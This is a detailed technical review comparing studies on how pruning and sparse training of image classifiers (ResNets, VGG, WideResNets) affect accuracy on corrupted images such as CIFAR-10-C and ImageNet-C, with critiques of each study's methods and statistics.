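The effect of corruption on prune potential varied by network. Under weight thresholding, WRN16-8 and VGG16 both had a prune potential of 98% on clean images. On corrupted images, VGG16 averaged 80.9%, with a minimum of zero, while WRN16-8 averaged 95.7%, with a minimum of 90.0%. WRN16-8, the wide network, could therefore lose nine tenths of its weights and stay within half a point of the unpruned network's accuracy on every corruption tested. Liebenwein's team suggest that a wide layer spreads noise over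 many channels and that a shallow network amplifies it less. This is plausible, but WRN16-8 differs from the other networks in several ways, and the team did not vary width alone.

The experiments also lacked a control for the effect of retraining. The pruned networks had far more training than their parents, all of it on clean images. Accuracy on some noises fell even at the lowest sparsities, when most of the weights remained, which is hard to explain by a shortage of weights. The extra rounds of training at a high learning rate might have caused part of the drop. A dense network retrained on the same schedule would have separated the effect of retraining from that of pruning.

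### A close copy can still be less accurate

Liebenwein's team expected pruned networks to resemble the dense networks they came from, and tested this in two ways. The first test compared the pixels each network relied on. For 2,000 CIFAR-10 test images, an algorithm repeatedly masked the pixel whose removal least reduced the network's confidence, until only 10% of the pixels remained. Pruned networks could confidently classify the images from the pixels selected with their original dense network, but a second dense network of the same design, trained from different random initial weights, could not.

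The other test added random noise to 1,000 images, 100 times over, and measured how often two networks predicted the same category and how far apart their output probabilities were. For ResNet-20, *Lost in Pruning* plots the results for weight-pruned networks at five sparsities from 15% to 94%. The pruned networks agreed with their parent more often than a separately trained network did, though agreement weakened as sparsity rose. At 98% sparsity, where clean accuracy had already fallen, the pixels that mattered to the pruned ResNet-20 were no longer useful to the other networks.

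It seems odd that networks so similar to their parent should lose accuracy on noise. But similarity and accuracy measure different things. If two networks classify the same images, the difference in their accuracy is

(share that only the parent gets right) − (share that only the other network gets right).

Suppose a dense parent correctly classifies 600 of 1,000 noisy images. A separately trained network gets 150 of those wrong but correctly classifies 150 that the parent missed. The two networks have the same accuracy, although they differ in correctness on 300 images. A pruned copy of the parent gets 70 of the 600 wrong and correctly classifies 30 that the parent missed. It differs from the parent in correctness on 100 images, but its accuracy is 4 points lower, which is eight times the 0.5-point margin used to define prune potential.

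Two networks that rarely disagree cannot differ much in accuracy, so functional similarity limits how much accuracy a network can lose through pruning. But the predictions that change can still include more new errors than corrections. Checking that a compressed model gives the same answer as its parent on 90% of noisy images could therefore easily miss a loss of several percentage points of accuracy.

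### Retraining with corrupted images

Liebenwein's team next asked whether sparse networks are unable to handle corruption or have not learned to. They added nine corruptions to the training images, both when training the dense network and when retraining it after each round of pruning. The nine were impulse and shot noise, motion, zoom and Gaussian blur, snow, contrast, elastic distortion and pixelation. Each image received one of these at random, or none. The team then tested the networks on corruptions left out of training, including Gaussian noise, fog, frost and JPEG compression.

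The table compares average and lowest prune potentials with and without this augmentation. The values without augmentation cover all the corruptions, while those with it cover only the held-out ones.

| Network and rule | Average, without → with | Lowest, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, weight thresholding | 66.7% → 84.7% | 0% → 72.6% |
| ResNet-110, weight thresholding | 77.9% → 93.2% | 0% → 88.7% |
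| VGG16, weight thresholding | 80.9% → 97.0% | 0% → 96.8% |
| ResNet-20, filter thresholding | 55.3% → 34.4% | 0% → 7.1% |
| ResNet-110, filter thresholding | 68.5% → 81.7% | 0% → 74.9% |
| VGG16, filter thresholding | 66.3% → 41.5% | 0% → 0% |

After weight pruning, a ResNet-20 with about a quarter of its weights left can be about as accurate on held-out corruptions as the dense network it was pruned from, if both have trained on similar corruptions. This is evidence against explaining the losses on noise simply by reduced capacity, at least at these sparsities. Liebenwein and colleagues argue that having many weights gives a network some protection during ordinary training, and that augmentation can replace this protection once the weights are pruned. The experiment supports the claim about augmentation but does not directly test the proposed role of the extra weights.

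The results for filter pruning are much less encouraging than the paper's overall conclusion. The average prune potential under filter thresholding fell for four of the six CIFAR-10 networks. The pruned networks did not necessarily get worse at classifying corrupted images, because augmentation presumably improved the dense parents too, which gave the pruned networks a higher accuracy to match. But an engineer who wants to keep the parent's new robustness may have to keep more of its filters.

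The held-out corruptions were also similar to the training ones. The networks had not seen Gaussian noise, but they had trained on impulse and shot noise, and Yin and colleagues had already found that training on noise improves robustness to other noise and to many blurs. Liebenwein's team acknowledge the overlap and expect larger losses on corruptions unlike those used in training.

They drew four guidelines from the study:

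- Do not prune if unexpected changes in the images may occur in use.
- Prune moderately if you know some of the likely changes when you train and prune.
- Prune fully if you can account for all of them during training.
- Use data augmentation during retraining to raise the prune potential.

The advice about augmentation is well supported for weight pruning. The advice not to prune at all is too strong as a general rule, given the WRN16-8 results. It also applies only when the dense parent is an option, and the study did not compare pruned networks with small dense ones. A more useful suggestion from the same paper is to hold out some types of corruption from training and test on them before deployment, as one does with test images.

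### A benchmark that found little harm

Mitra, Schwalbe and Klein (2024) reached a far more optimistic conclusion in *Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs*. They pruned trained CIFAR-10 networks by 10% to 70%, fine-tuned them for 40 epochs at a constant low learning rate, and tested them on 15 corruptions at all five severities. They ran each experiment three times and reported the mean accuracy across corruptions at each severity.

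Mitra and colleagues applied magnitude pruning to the weights of VGG-19 and PreResNet-110, and removed the filters with the smallest absolute weights from VGG-16 and ResNet-110. In both cases, corrupted accuracy stayed level or improved at every severity. They also tried channel pruning on VGG-19 and ResNet-164. This method adds a penalty during the original training that pushes the scaling factors of unneeded channels towards zero, then removes the channels with the smallest factors. VGG-19 again lost no corrupted accuracy, but ResNet-164 began to lose it at a pruning ratio of about 60%. They suggest that wider networks may cope better because they spread the information that compensates for corruption over many channels. Liebenwein's team made a similar guess about WRN16-8.

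The filter-pruning ratios count only the layers that Mitra's team chose to prune. In ResNet-110, these were the first layers of the blocks in the first of three stages. With the standard layer widths, removing 70% of those filters, along with the next layer's weights that take their output, deletes about 58,000 of 1.7 million weights, or roughly 3%, so it is not surprising that robustness didn't change. In VGG-16, the chosen layers hold most of the weights, and removing 70% of their filters deletes nearly 80% of the network. Its unchanged robustness is therefore stronger evidence that a network can be heavily pruned without becoming less robust.

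### Whether the two studies conflict

Differences in sparsity explain much of the disagreement. In the MIT study, the average prune potential on corrupted images under weight thresholding was 77.9% for ResNet-110 and 80.9% for VGG16. Mitra's team, using networks of similar design, stopped at 70%. The MIT results therefore suggest that pruning within the range the 2024 benchmark covers would cause little or no loss of accuracy on most corruptions.

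The apparent conflict concerns noise, where Liebenwein's team found losses at any sparsity. Prune potential is much more sensitive to such losses than average accuracy is. Suppose pruning lowers accuracy by 3 points on each of the three noises in the standard set and leaves it unchanged on the other 12 corruptions. The average falls by 0.6 points, which is hard to see on a graph where accuracy ranges from over 90% down to less than 55%, and a small gain on the blurs would cancel it. The prune potential on each noise would still be zero, so the two teams could have tested the same network and described it in opposite terms.

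Retraining might explain the difference. Forty epochs at a low learning rate change the surviving weights much less than a dozen full training runs do, so if the long retraining caused part of the MIT losses, the shorter procedure would avoid that part. Severity does not explain the difference, since Mitra's team included severities 4 and 5, where damage should be easier to find. Separate results for each corruption on the 2024 networks would show whether they lost accuracy on noise.

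So far, the studies' findings on average corrupted accuracy are compatible up to about 70% sparsity, but their findings on noise are inconclusive. The claim by Mitra's team that pruning "has no negative impact" on corruption robustness is too broad, given their own result for ResNet-164.

### At 80% and 90% sparsity

More recent experiments cover the range that the 2024 benchmark left out. They average over all corruptions and severities, so the result cannot come from a small difference on one type of noise. In *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Ueno, Hayashi and Kato (2026) pruned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet. With the older Optimal Brain Damage method, 80% sparsity lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 points and corrupted accuracy by 3.7. For ordinary ResNets on the full ImageNet, a one-point difference in clean accuracy goes with a difference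 of about 1.5 points in corrupted accuracy, so the loss in corrupted accuracy here looks disproportionately large.

Ueno's team changed two things to reduce it. All their networks trained with a form of sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights that still work well after a small harmful nudge:

minimise over W the largest loss(W + ε), with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ.

Pruned weights stay at zero, so the average nudge per original weight shrinks as sparsity rises. The team compensated by multiplying ρ by 1/√(1 − s), where s is the sparsity. This factor is 2.2 at 80% sparsity. Optimal Brain Damage scores a weight's importance by multiplying its square by an estimate of the loss's curvature. The team also replaced the square with the absolute value. The table shows the effect of each change at 80% sparsity.

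| ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100 | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 82.91% | 44.58% |
| Old score, fixed ρ | 81.81% | 40.86% |
| Old score, adjusted ρ | 81.37% | 40.34% |
| New score, fixed ρ | 82.85% | 44.04% |
| New score, adjusted ρ | 83.14% | 44.45% |

The new score alone recovered 3.2 of the 3.7 lost points. The adjusted nudge added another 0.4, which is within the variation between runs, and it did not help the old score. Ueno and colleagues present the new score as an optional addition to their training method, but in this comparison it accounted for most of the improvement. At 90% sparsity, corrupted accuracy was 1.4 points below the dense network's with both changes, compared with 5.0 points below with the old score and fixed ρ.

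Training for flatness may still help compared with training without it. *SAFE* (2025) reports better accuracy on CIFAR-10-C for sparse networks trained for flatness than for networks pruned with ADMM, a method that alternates between reducing the training error and enforcing sparsity. Ueno's experiment cannot measure that benefit because its baselines already used sharpness-aware training.

The pruning schedule may have worsened the older score's results. Sparsity rose with the cube of training time, so a network being pruned to 80% sparsity had lost only about 31% of its weights by epoch 160 of 220, when the learning rate dropped to its lowest value. The rest of the pruning took place in the last 60 epochs, which left the network little time to recover. But the new score was used with the same schedule and removed the same number of weights. At 80% sparsity, the choice of which weights to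 remove changed corrupted accuracy by about 3 points and clean accuracy by only 1 point.

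## Lottery-ticket pruning that kept or raised robustness

Some pruning methods seem to raise accuracy on corrupted images. In *A Winning Hand*, Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021) used six methods to remove up to 95% of the weights from CIFAR-10 classifiers. Two of the methods lowered accuracy on corrupted images, much as the Google and MIT teams had found, but the other four generally raised it.

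The team, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, suspected that the earlier losses came from unsuitable pruning methods or from networks with too few weights to spare. They proposed that if a network is large enough, some compression scheme can produce a compact version that performs at least about as well as the original on both clean and corrupted images. The Google audit does not contradict this proposal, because it tested only gradual pruning and the proposal requires only that some good method exists.

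### Six pruning methods

The four successful methods derive from the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed in 2018. It holds that a dense network with random starting weights contains a sparse subnetwork that could match the dense network's accuracy if trained alone from the same starting weights. To find one, researchers train the dense network, remove the smallest weights, return the rest to their starting values and train again. A stronger version holds that a large enough random network contains sparse subnetworks that are accurate without any training of their weights.

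| Method | When it removes weights | What happens to the remaining weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Once, after full training | They train a little longer at the final, low learning rate |
| Gradual magnitude pruning | In small steps during training | They continue to train |
| Weight rewinding | After each of many full training runs | They return to their values from early in training, then train in full again |
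| Learning-rate rewinding | After each of many full training runs | They keep their trained values, but the learning-rate schedule restarts |
| Edge-popup | Throughout a search of a random network | They never change |
| Biprop | Throughout a search of a random network | Each becomes a sign multiplied by a shared scale |

If a weight was 0.05 early in training and 0.30 at the end, weight rewinding resets it to 0.05. Learning-rate rewinding leaves it at 0.30 but makes the next updates large again, so the weight can still change a lot. Pruning usually removes 20% of the remaining weights per round, so reaching 95% sparsity takes 14 rounds, and the final network has been through 15 full training runs.

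*Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning* introduced learning-rate rewinding, a simpler form of weight rewinding, and found it at least as accurate on clean images. *Reproducibility Study* (2021) repeated some of these experiments. A ResNet-110 with 89.3% of its weights removed in one step scored 93.74% on CIFAR-10 after learning-rate rewinding, 93.73% after weight rewinding and 93.32% after fine-tuning, compared with 94.29% for the dense network. These similar clean accuracies give little reason to expect the methods to differ much on corrupted images.

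According to *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024), Gadhikar and Burkholz (2024) sought to understand why learning-rate rewinding works well by studying its ability to flip weight signs early and to cope with disturbed signs. A weight has to pass through zero to change sign, which is easier when updates are large.

Edge-popup works quite differently. It gives every random weight a score, and the network uses only the weights with the highest scores, such as the top 10% for 90% sparsity. Training changes the scores and leaves the weights alone. For a weight w that connects unit u to unit v, the update is

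s ← s − η · (∂L/∂I_v) · w · Z_u.

Here s is the score, η the learning rate, L the training loss, I_v the total input to v and Z_u the output of u. The product w · Z_u is what the connection adds to v's input, or would add if the network were using it. The score rises if adding this product would reduce the loss, so a connection that dropped out earlier can return. In the Livermore experiments, edge-popup started from weights with random signs and the same magnitude within each layer.

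Biprop searches a random network in a similar way and also reduces each selected weight to its sign, multiplied by a shared scale. It therefore combines pruning with one-bit quantization.

### Corrupted accuracy by method

Diffenderfer and colleagues pruned five VGG- and ResNet-style networks of different sizes to 50%, 60%, 80%, 90% and 95% sparsity, using six methods. They ran every combination of network, sparsity and method five times, producing 750 pruned networks, and also trained each network five times without pruning. All six methods removed individual weights from anywhere in the network, so some layers could lose more than others. The team compared the accuracy of each group of pruned networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10-C with the average for the unpruned networks.

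Fine-tuning and gradual pruning lowered accuracy on corrupted images, particularly at high sparsity. Weight rewinding and learning-rate rewinding gave moderate, consistent accuracy gains on both clean and corrupted images. Edge-popup and biprop raised accuracy on corrupted images more, even when their clean accuracy was slightly below the dense network's. Both methods needed large networks to do this at high sparsity, which fits the condition in the team's hypothesis.

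Some of the gain from rewinding on corrupted images may reflect higher clean accuracy. Higher clean accuracy cannot explain the cases where edge-popup or biprop lost accuracy on clean images but gained it on corrupted ones. These cases are the study's best evidence that a compressed network can have higher effective robustness than a dense one.

Still, sparsity may not be the cause. Biprop's one-bit weights could have been responsible, so the team also compared edge-popup networks that had full-precision weights with ones that had binary weights. They concluded that the gains may come from searching a random network and not solely from binarization. The networks may also be more robust because their weights stay at random values. This is hard to test with edge-popup, because at 0% sparsity the network would use every random weight and could not learn to classify anything.

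### Sensitivity to single frequencies

CIFAR-10-C covers only some kinds of change to an image, and a pruning method might happen to suit those. The Livermore team therefore also used Fourier heatmaps, a technique from Yin and colleagues' work on image frequencies. Each test adds a single wave to every test image:

X′ = X + r · ε · U.

U is a wave of one frequency and direction, r is randomly +1 or −1, and ε sets the size of the change. The researchers measure the error rate on all the altered images, record it as one point on a map, and repeat this for every other wave. The lowest frequencies are at the centre of the map and the highest at the edges. Dark and bright areas show which fine or coarse patterns lead the network to misclassify images.

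Diffenderfer's team used ε values of 3, 4 and 6. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a wave with ε = 4 changes a typical pixel by about an eighth of the full range, because its energy is spread over 32 × 32 pixels.

The main comparison used Conv8, a small VGG-style network, at 80% sparsity. Edge-popup and biprop lowered the error rate at nearly all frequencies, by up to 50 percentage points. Weight rewinding and learning-rate rewinding lowered it mildly to moderately across much of the frequency range, and learning-rate rewinding did better in a few parts of that range. Fine-tuning and gradual pruning raised the error rate at more frequencies than the other methods did, in some cases by 10 percentage points.

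Edge-popup and biprop also gave different maps when every layer had the same sparsity. Networks with the same fraction of weights removed can therefore tolerate different image changes, depending on which weights were removed.

The heatmaps make it less likely that the gains are specific to CIFAR-10-C. But real corruption usually combines many frequencies, and some of it depends on the image. Blur, for instance, removes detail from a photograph, while a heatmap test adds the same wave to every photograph. The 50-point improvement is the largest at any frequency, so it does not show how large the gain is on ordinary noise or fog.

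### Attempts to explain the gains

In *Models Out of Line* (2022), Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the same six methods by type of corruption. Several of them had worked on the earlier study, so this is more a follow-up than an independent check. The team pruned Conv8, ResNet-18 and VGG16 to the same five sparsities and sorted the CIFAR-10-C corruptions by the frequencies they change. Brightness and contrast mostly affect low frequencies, defocus blur and pixelation middle ones, and Gaussian and impulse noise high ones.

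For each network design and method, the researchers fitted a line relating clean to corrupted accuracy across sparsities. Clean accuracy often predicted accuracy well under low-frequency corruptions, but poorly under pixelation and noise. With edge-popup and biprop, the relationship for high-frequency corruptions could reverse, so that networks with lower clean accuracy did better on noise.

For networks pruned by these two methods, choosing the sparsity with the best clean accuracy could mean choosing one of the worst on noise. Much of their advantage is on noise corruptions, where the Google and MIT studies found the largest losses.

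The team then looked for a property of the networks that would predict their accuracy on corrupted images. One candidate was the size of the Jacobian, which measures how much a network's outputs change after a tiny change to the pixels. A smaller Jacobian should make a network less sensitive to random disturbances. Jacobian size rarely predicted accuracy on corrupted images well, but it did for the rewinding methods on middle-frequency corruptions.

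They also designed a test using the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (where its peaks fall). Phase carries most of the visible structure, such as edges. For 5,000 pairs of CIFAR-10 images, the researchers changed the first image's low-frequency amplitudes into the second's over 100 steps. They left the first image's phase unchanged, so a person would still recognise that image at the end.

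A robust network's prediction should stay the same for longer along this path, and its output probabilities should fluctuate less. Both measures sometimes predicted accuracy on corrupted images, particularly for edge-popup and biprop, but neither explained most of the differences on high-frequency corruptions, where these methods help most. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues concluded that no known measure consistently explains robustness.

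Researchers at the University of Utah and Livermore took another approach. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robustness Lottery*, built a visual tool to compare the features that pruned networks compute just before the final layer. The final layer scores each category by combining these features with the category's own set of weights. Apart from any added constant, the score is

v = ‖f‖ · ‖w‖ · cos θ,

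where f is the list of features, w the category's weights and θ the angle between them. A corruption can therefore reduce the correct category's lead by shrinking the features or by turning them towards another category. The tool tracks the length, the angle and the resulting margin for each image.

Li and colleagues found that features are arranged very differently in robust, untrained subnetworks than in normally trained networks. This suggests that biprop, the random-network method they tested, does more than find a smaller copy of an ordinary classifier. The result does not show which of these differences protects against noise.

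### Adding data augmentation and ensembles

Diffenderfer's team next tested whether pruning could be combined with other ways to improve robustness. They trained networks with AugMix, which applies randomly chosen alterations to a training image and blends the results with the original. A WideResNet-18, a ResNet-18 with wider layers, scored 91.24% on CIFAR-10-C when pruned to 96% sparsity with learning-rate rewinding. This was over two points higher than a dense AugMix-trained ResNeXt-29, which was then among the best networks trained without extra data.

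The two-point margin reflects both pruning and the use of a different, larger starting network, so it does not isolate the effect of pruning. The result does show that a network with about 4% of its weights left can reach very high accuracy on corrupted images, which is probably more useful to someone with limited memory.

The team then combined several sparse networks into ensembles, which they called decks. They trained half the networks in each deck with AugMix and half with Gaussian noise added to the images. The simpler kind of deck averages the predictions of all its networks, while the other uses a gate to select which half to run.

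The gate compares the frequencies in the incoming images with those in augmented training images. It works as follows:

1. For each image, compute the average power at each frequency and take the reciprocal. Photographs have little power at high frequencies, so this gives fine detail more weight. Scale the resulting list of numbers to length 1 and call it u(X).
2. In advance, store these lists for 5,000 AugMix training images and 5,000 with Gaussian noise.
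3. Average the lists for a batch of 100 test images, Y₁ to Y₁₀₀.
4. For each augmentation, find the stored image closest to that average: d = minᵢ ‖u(Xᵢ) − (1/100) Σⱼ u(Yⱼ)‖.
5. Run only the networks that trained with the augmentation that has the smaller d.

The best deck contained six WideResNet-18s and scored 96.8% on clean images and 92.75% on CIFAR-10-C. The previous best, a dense ResNet-50 trained with extra data and a compute-heavy form of adversarial training, scored 94.93% and 92.17%. On CIFAR-100, a gated deck scored 80.6% on clean images and 71.3% on corrupted images, against a previous best of 78.9% and 65.14%.

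Choosing half the networks made the gated decks about twice as fast as the averaging ones. In decks of two, it also raised accuracy on corrupted images by 1 to 2 points. But the choice relies on a batch of 100 similar images, which a phone classifying a single photograph does not have. The benchmark keeps each corruption separate, so a batch can easily consist entirely of foggy or noisy pictures. A camera in steady rain could collect similar batches. A server receiving photographs from many users would mix good and bad images, and the gating might choose the wrong networks for some of them.

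Gaussian noise is also one of the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, so the decks' scores partly reflect performance on a corruption they were trained on. The benchmark's makers asked researchers not to train on its corruptions, and Fridovich-Keil and colleagues confirmed that training with Gaussian noise helps on Gaussian and impulse noise. This objection does not apply to the single network that reached 91.24%, because it trained with AugMix alone.

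The best deck needed 53.58 megabytes, compared with 94.12 for the ResNet-50. The smallest decks of binary networks needed 1.67 megabytes and were comparable to the dense baseline in both kinds of accuracy. These sizes are theoretical, and Diffenderfer and colleagues acknowledge that achieving the savings in practice would require specialised hardware. The best deck's figure is 8.93 megabytes per network, enough for 2.2 million 32-bit numbers, or about 5% of the weights in a ResNet-18 of double width. It apparently excludes the space needed to record where the remaining weights belong.

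### What the approximation theorem proves

The Livermore team also offered theoretical support, based on earlier proofs of the strong lottery ticket hypothesis. Take a dense network with depth ℓ, width w and weights of limited size, which has the desired clean and corrupted accuracy. The theorem concerns a random network with binary weights, depth 2ℓ and a width of order

ℓ · w^(3/2) / ε + ℓ · w · log(ℓw/δ).

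With probability at least 1 − δ, this random network contains a subnetwork whose outputs differ from the dense network's by at most ε. If that bound applies to each category's score, the subnetwork and the dense network can predict different categories only when the dense network's top two scores are within 2ε of each other. For small ε, the two would then give nearly the same answers on clean and foggy images, provided the theorem's assumptions cover both.

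For a dense network with 10 layers of width 100, and ε and δ both set to 0.01, the first term is 1,000,000 and the second is about 11,500. The theorem therefore requires a random network with 20 layers and a width of roughly a million, up to a constant factor. It does not cover the experiments, in which the team found sparse networks inside the same architecture as the dense baseline. Later work has improved the bounds.

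The theorem also proves only that the subnetwork exists, not that edge-popup or biprop will find it. It gives no reason to prefer learning-rate rewinding to fine-tuning. It also doesn't explain the observed improvements in robustness over dense networks, because the subnetwork approximates the dense network, including its mistakes.

A separate result for the decks of pruned networks bounds the loss of robustness on a corruption by the distance between the corrupted images and the augmented training images. This supports choosing networks whose training images resemble the test images. The bound does not depend on the classifier, so it would apply equally to an ensemble of dense networks.

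### The same procedure in the MIT study

The most puzzling Livermore result is the success of learning-rate rewinding. Liebenwein and colleagues at MIT used almost the same procedure in their weight thresholding experiments, but found that it often reduced accuracy on noisy images.

| | MIT | Livermore |
|---|---|---|
| Main measure | Highest sparsity that costs at most 0.5 points, for each corruption separately | Change in accuracy averaged over 15 corruptions |
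| Compared with | The network's own dense parent | The average of five dense runs |
| CIFAR-10 networks | Six, three of them narrow ResNets | Five VGG- and ResNet-style networks |
| Data | CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Pascal VOC | CIFAR-10; also CIFAR-100 for the augmentation and ensemble tests |

The two studies agree better on clean images, where the MIT procedure could also produce sparse networks that were more accurate than their dense parents. After weight thresholding, VGG16's error rate was 1.01 percentage points lower at 97.9% sparsity, and ResNet-56's was 0.53 points lower at 92.9%.

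This improvement affects the MIT team's difference in excess error, which subtracts the change in error on clean images from the change on corrupted ones. Suppose a pruned network makes 1 point fewer errors on clean images and 0.4 points fewer on corrupted ones. Its difference in excess error is −0.4 − (−1), or 0.6 points, which counts as disproportionate harm. The same network gains 0.4 points of accuracy on corrupted images by the Livermore measure. Both results are correct, but the pruned network would be the better choice for a camera because it makes fewer errors on both kinds of image.

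The measures cannot explain everything, because most MIT networks lost accuracy on at least one corruption at every sparsity tested. As with the benchmark by Mitra's team, an average could hide such losses, so rewound networks may be somewhat better overall but worse on a few kinds of noise.

Network size probably matters as well. According to *Reproducibility Study*, a ResNet-20 compressed 9.35-fold has 29,000 weights left, so the dense version has only about 271,000. The usual ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 has about 11 million weights and keeps about 560,000 at 95% sparsity, twice as many as an unpruned ResNet-20. The same percentage of pruning could therefore affect the two networks differently.

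MIT's own results partly support this explanation. WRN16-8, the network that stayed robust under heavy pruning, also has about 11 million weights. But VGG16 is larger and did not stay robust, so how the weights are arranged in the network may matter as much as how many there are.

Neither study controlled for training time by giving a dense network the same restarts as the pruned ones. In *A Winning Hand*, the dense baselines trained once, while the rewound networks went through many full training runs. Of the four methods that train weights, the two that raised accuracy on corrupted images also trained the longest, so some of their advantage might come from the repeated restarts rather than from removing weights. The paper varied the number of rewinding steps in an appendix, but at a given final sparsity, more steps mean both more training and smaller cuts at each step.

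But extra training cannot explain why the studies disagree, because MIT's pruned networks had it too. It also cannot explain the gains from edge-popup and biprop, which never train the weights. These two methods are therefore stronger evidence than rewinding that compression can accompany better robustness.

None of the Livermore results covers ImageNet-C. *A Winning Hand* tests pruned networks only on the small CIFAR images, and Fridovich-Keil and colleagues tested theirs only on CIFAR-10, though they used ImageNet for other experiments. The MIT study provides some evidence about how the rewinding procedure performs on larger photographs. Under weight thresholding, ResNet-18's average prune potential was 22 percentage points lower on ImageNet-C than on clean images. For the much larger ResNet-101, the average fell only from 81.6% to 76.8%, although prune potential was still zero for at least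 one corruption.

These figures suggest that pruning with rewinding can remove about three quarters of the weights in large ImageNet networks with little loss of accuracy on most corruptions. They do not show whether average accuracy on corrupted images rises, as it did on CIFAR-10, because prune potential does not measure gains in accuracy. Neither Livermore study reports results on corrupted ImageNet images for edge-popup or biprop, the methods that produced the largest gains.

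## Networks trained to be sparse from the start

Dynamic sparse training starts with a random sparse network and trains its weights in the usual way, while repeatedly changing which connections the network has. The rewinding methods, by contrast, train a dense network before removing anything, and edge-popup and biprop never train the weights they keep. In *Dynamic Sparse Training Versus Dense Training*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) proposed that, at low sparsity, dynamic sparse training makes networks more robust to corrupted images than ordinary dense training. The gains they found are mostly small. Extra training is a possible cause of the gains from rewinding, but it cannot explain these gains, because the sparse and dense networks trained for the same number of epochs.

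### The remove-and-regrow cycle

Training begins with a random mask that marks each connection as active or inactive. At regular intervals the algorithm removes the active weights with the smallest absolute values and activates other connections in their place. Ordinary training then continues until the next update.

For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Wu's team updated the mask every 2,000 training steps, or a little over 200 times in 90 epochs. Each update replaced 10% of the active weights at first. At 10% sparsity, the network has 23.0 million active weights and 2.6 million inactive ones, so an early update replaces about 2.3 million weights. Nearly all of the connections can be active at some point during training, but never all at once.

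The study covers four algorithms. They differ in how many weights are active during training and in how they choose new connections.

| Algorithm | Active weights during training | New connections in the original version |
|---|---|---|
| SET | Constant | Random |
| RigL | Constant | Those with the largest gradients |
| MEST | Slightly above the target, with a surplus that shrinks to zero | Random |
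| GraNet | Well above the target at first, then falling to it | Those with the largest gradients |

The gradient of an inactive connection estimates how much the training loss would change if its weight moved away from zero. RigL must compute gradients for all weights at each update, including inactive ones, while SET does not. For a final CIFAR network that keeps 30% of its weights, MEST starts with 33% and GraNet with 80%. GraNet therefore resembles gradual pruning, except that it restores some connections after each cut.

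To make the algorithms easier to compare, Wu and colleagues removed weights by magnitude in all of them, and ran MEST and GraNet with both random and gradient-based regrowth.

### How large the gains are

The table gives accuracy on corrupted inputs for the versions with gradient-based regrowth. ImageNet-C-bar contains ten corruptions chosen to look unlike those in ImageNet-C, and the corruptions in ImageNet-3DCC depend on the scene's three-dimensional layout. DeiT is a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The last two rows are for networks that recognise human actions in corrupted video.

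| Test set | Network | Sparsity | Dense | RigL | MEST | GraNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | VGG16 | 40% | 73.32% | 73.64% | 73.47% | 73.32% |
| CIFAR-100-C | ResNet34 | 40% | 51.65% | 52.56% | 52.56% | 51.78% |
| TinyImageNet-C | EfficientNet-B0 | 40% | 15.42% | 16.46% | 16.50% | 15.82% |
| ImageNet-C | ResNet-50 | 10% | 38.38% | 38.70% | 38.64% | 38.72% |
| ImageNet-C-bar | ResNet-50 | 10% | 40.38% | 41.44% | 40.50% | 41.07% |
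| ImageNet-3DCC | ResNet-50 | 10% | 43.62% | 44.08% | 43.87% | 44.46% |
| ImageNet-C | DeiT-base | 10% | 54.68% | 54.73% | 55.15% | 54.94% |
| UCF101 video | 3D ResNet-50 | 10% | 51.14% | 52.71% | 53.00% | 53.57% |
| UCF101 video | I3D | 10% | 53.58% | 55.00% | 56.30% | 55.21% |

No sparse method did worse than dense training in any of the nine cases. Wu's team concluded that every sparse method beat dense training in all nine, but GraNet only tied it on CIFAR-10-C. The average gain across the seven image cases was about half a point, and on ImageNet-C the ResNet-50 gained only 0.26 to 0.34 points. The video networks gained 1.4 to 2.7 points.

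These 27 comparisons are not fully independent. Three rows test the same ResNet-50 networks on different corruptions, and the three sparse methods in each row share one dense baseline. If that baseline was by chance slightly worse than usual, all three methods would appear better than dense training.

The summary gives no run-to-run variation. Wu's team trained the CIFAR and TinyImageNet networks three times each and reported no repeats for ImageNet. As a rough guide, Ueno and colleagues found standard deviations of 0.46 points on CIFAR-10-C and 0.44 on CIFAR-100-C over three runs of dense ResNet-18 networks. If the results from Wu's team vary by a similar amount, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 0.37 points. The 0.91-point gain on CIFAR-100-C would then probably be real, while the 0.32-point gain on CIFAR-10-C could easily be due to chance.

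In *Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Pruning for Robust Sparse Networks*, Bair, Yin and colleagues (2023) reported intervals of ±0.12 to ±0.20 points over three repeats for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. A gain of 0.3 points, possibly from a single run, is not much larger than these intervals.

The choice of sparsity may also make the results look better than they would at other levels. Wu's team describe the table as a snapshot at a particular sparsity and don't say how they chose it. They tested the CIFAR and TinyImageNet networks at five levels from 30% to 70%. On CIFAR-100-C and TinyImageNet-C, sparse training generally helped across this range, so the choice of 40% for the table matters little there. On CIFAR-10-C, it helped only at some levels, including 40%.

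The only sparsity level in the table for ImageNet is 10%, which compresses the network very little. It reduces ResNet-50's weights from 25.56 to 23.00 million and its computation by 5%. At 32 bits per weight, leaving out the zeros saves about 10 of 102 megabytes, but a simple map of their positions, with one bit per weight, takes up 3 megabytes. At 8 bits per weight, the map would be larger than the saving. Wu's team do not present their result mainly as a way to save resources, and they note that the savings in computation are theoretical on most current hardware. Training may not be faster either. According to *SparseOpt* (2026), dynamic sparse training converges much more slowly than dense training and often needs about as much time to reach similar accuracy.

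One small experiment did use high sparsity. Wu's team trained a simple network without filters on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. At 95% sparsity, SET raised accuracy on corrupted pictures from 19.8% to 25.6%, with a spread of 0.3 points in each case. The gain is much larger than that spread, but guessing among the ten categories would score 10%, so neither network is much use on corrupted pictures.

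Better accuracy on ordinary photographs probably does not explain the ImageNet gains. On ImageNetV2, the dense ResNet-50 averaged 71.79% and the three sparse ones averaged 71.64%, 71.90% and 72.13%, a negligible difference in practice.

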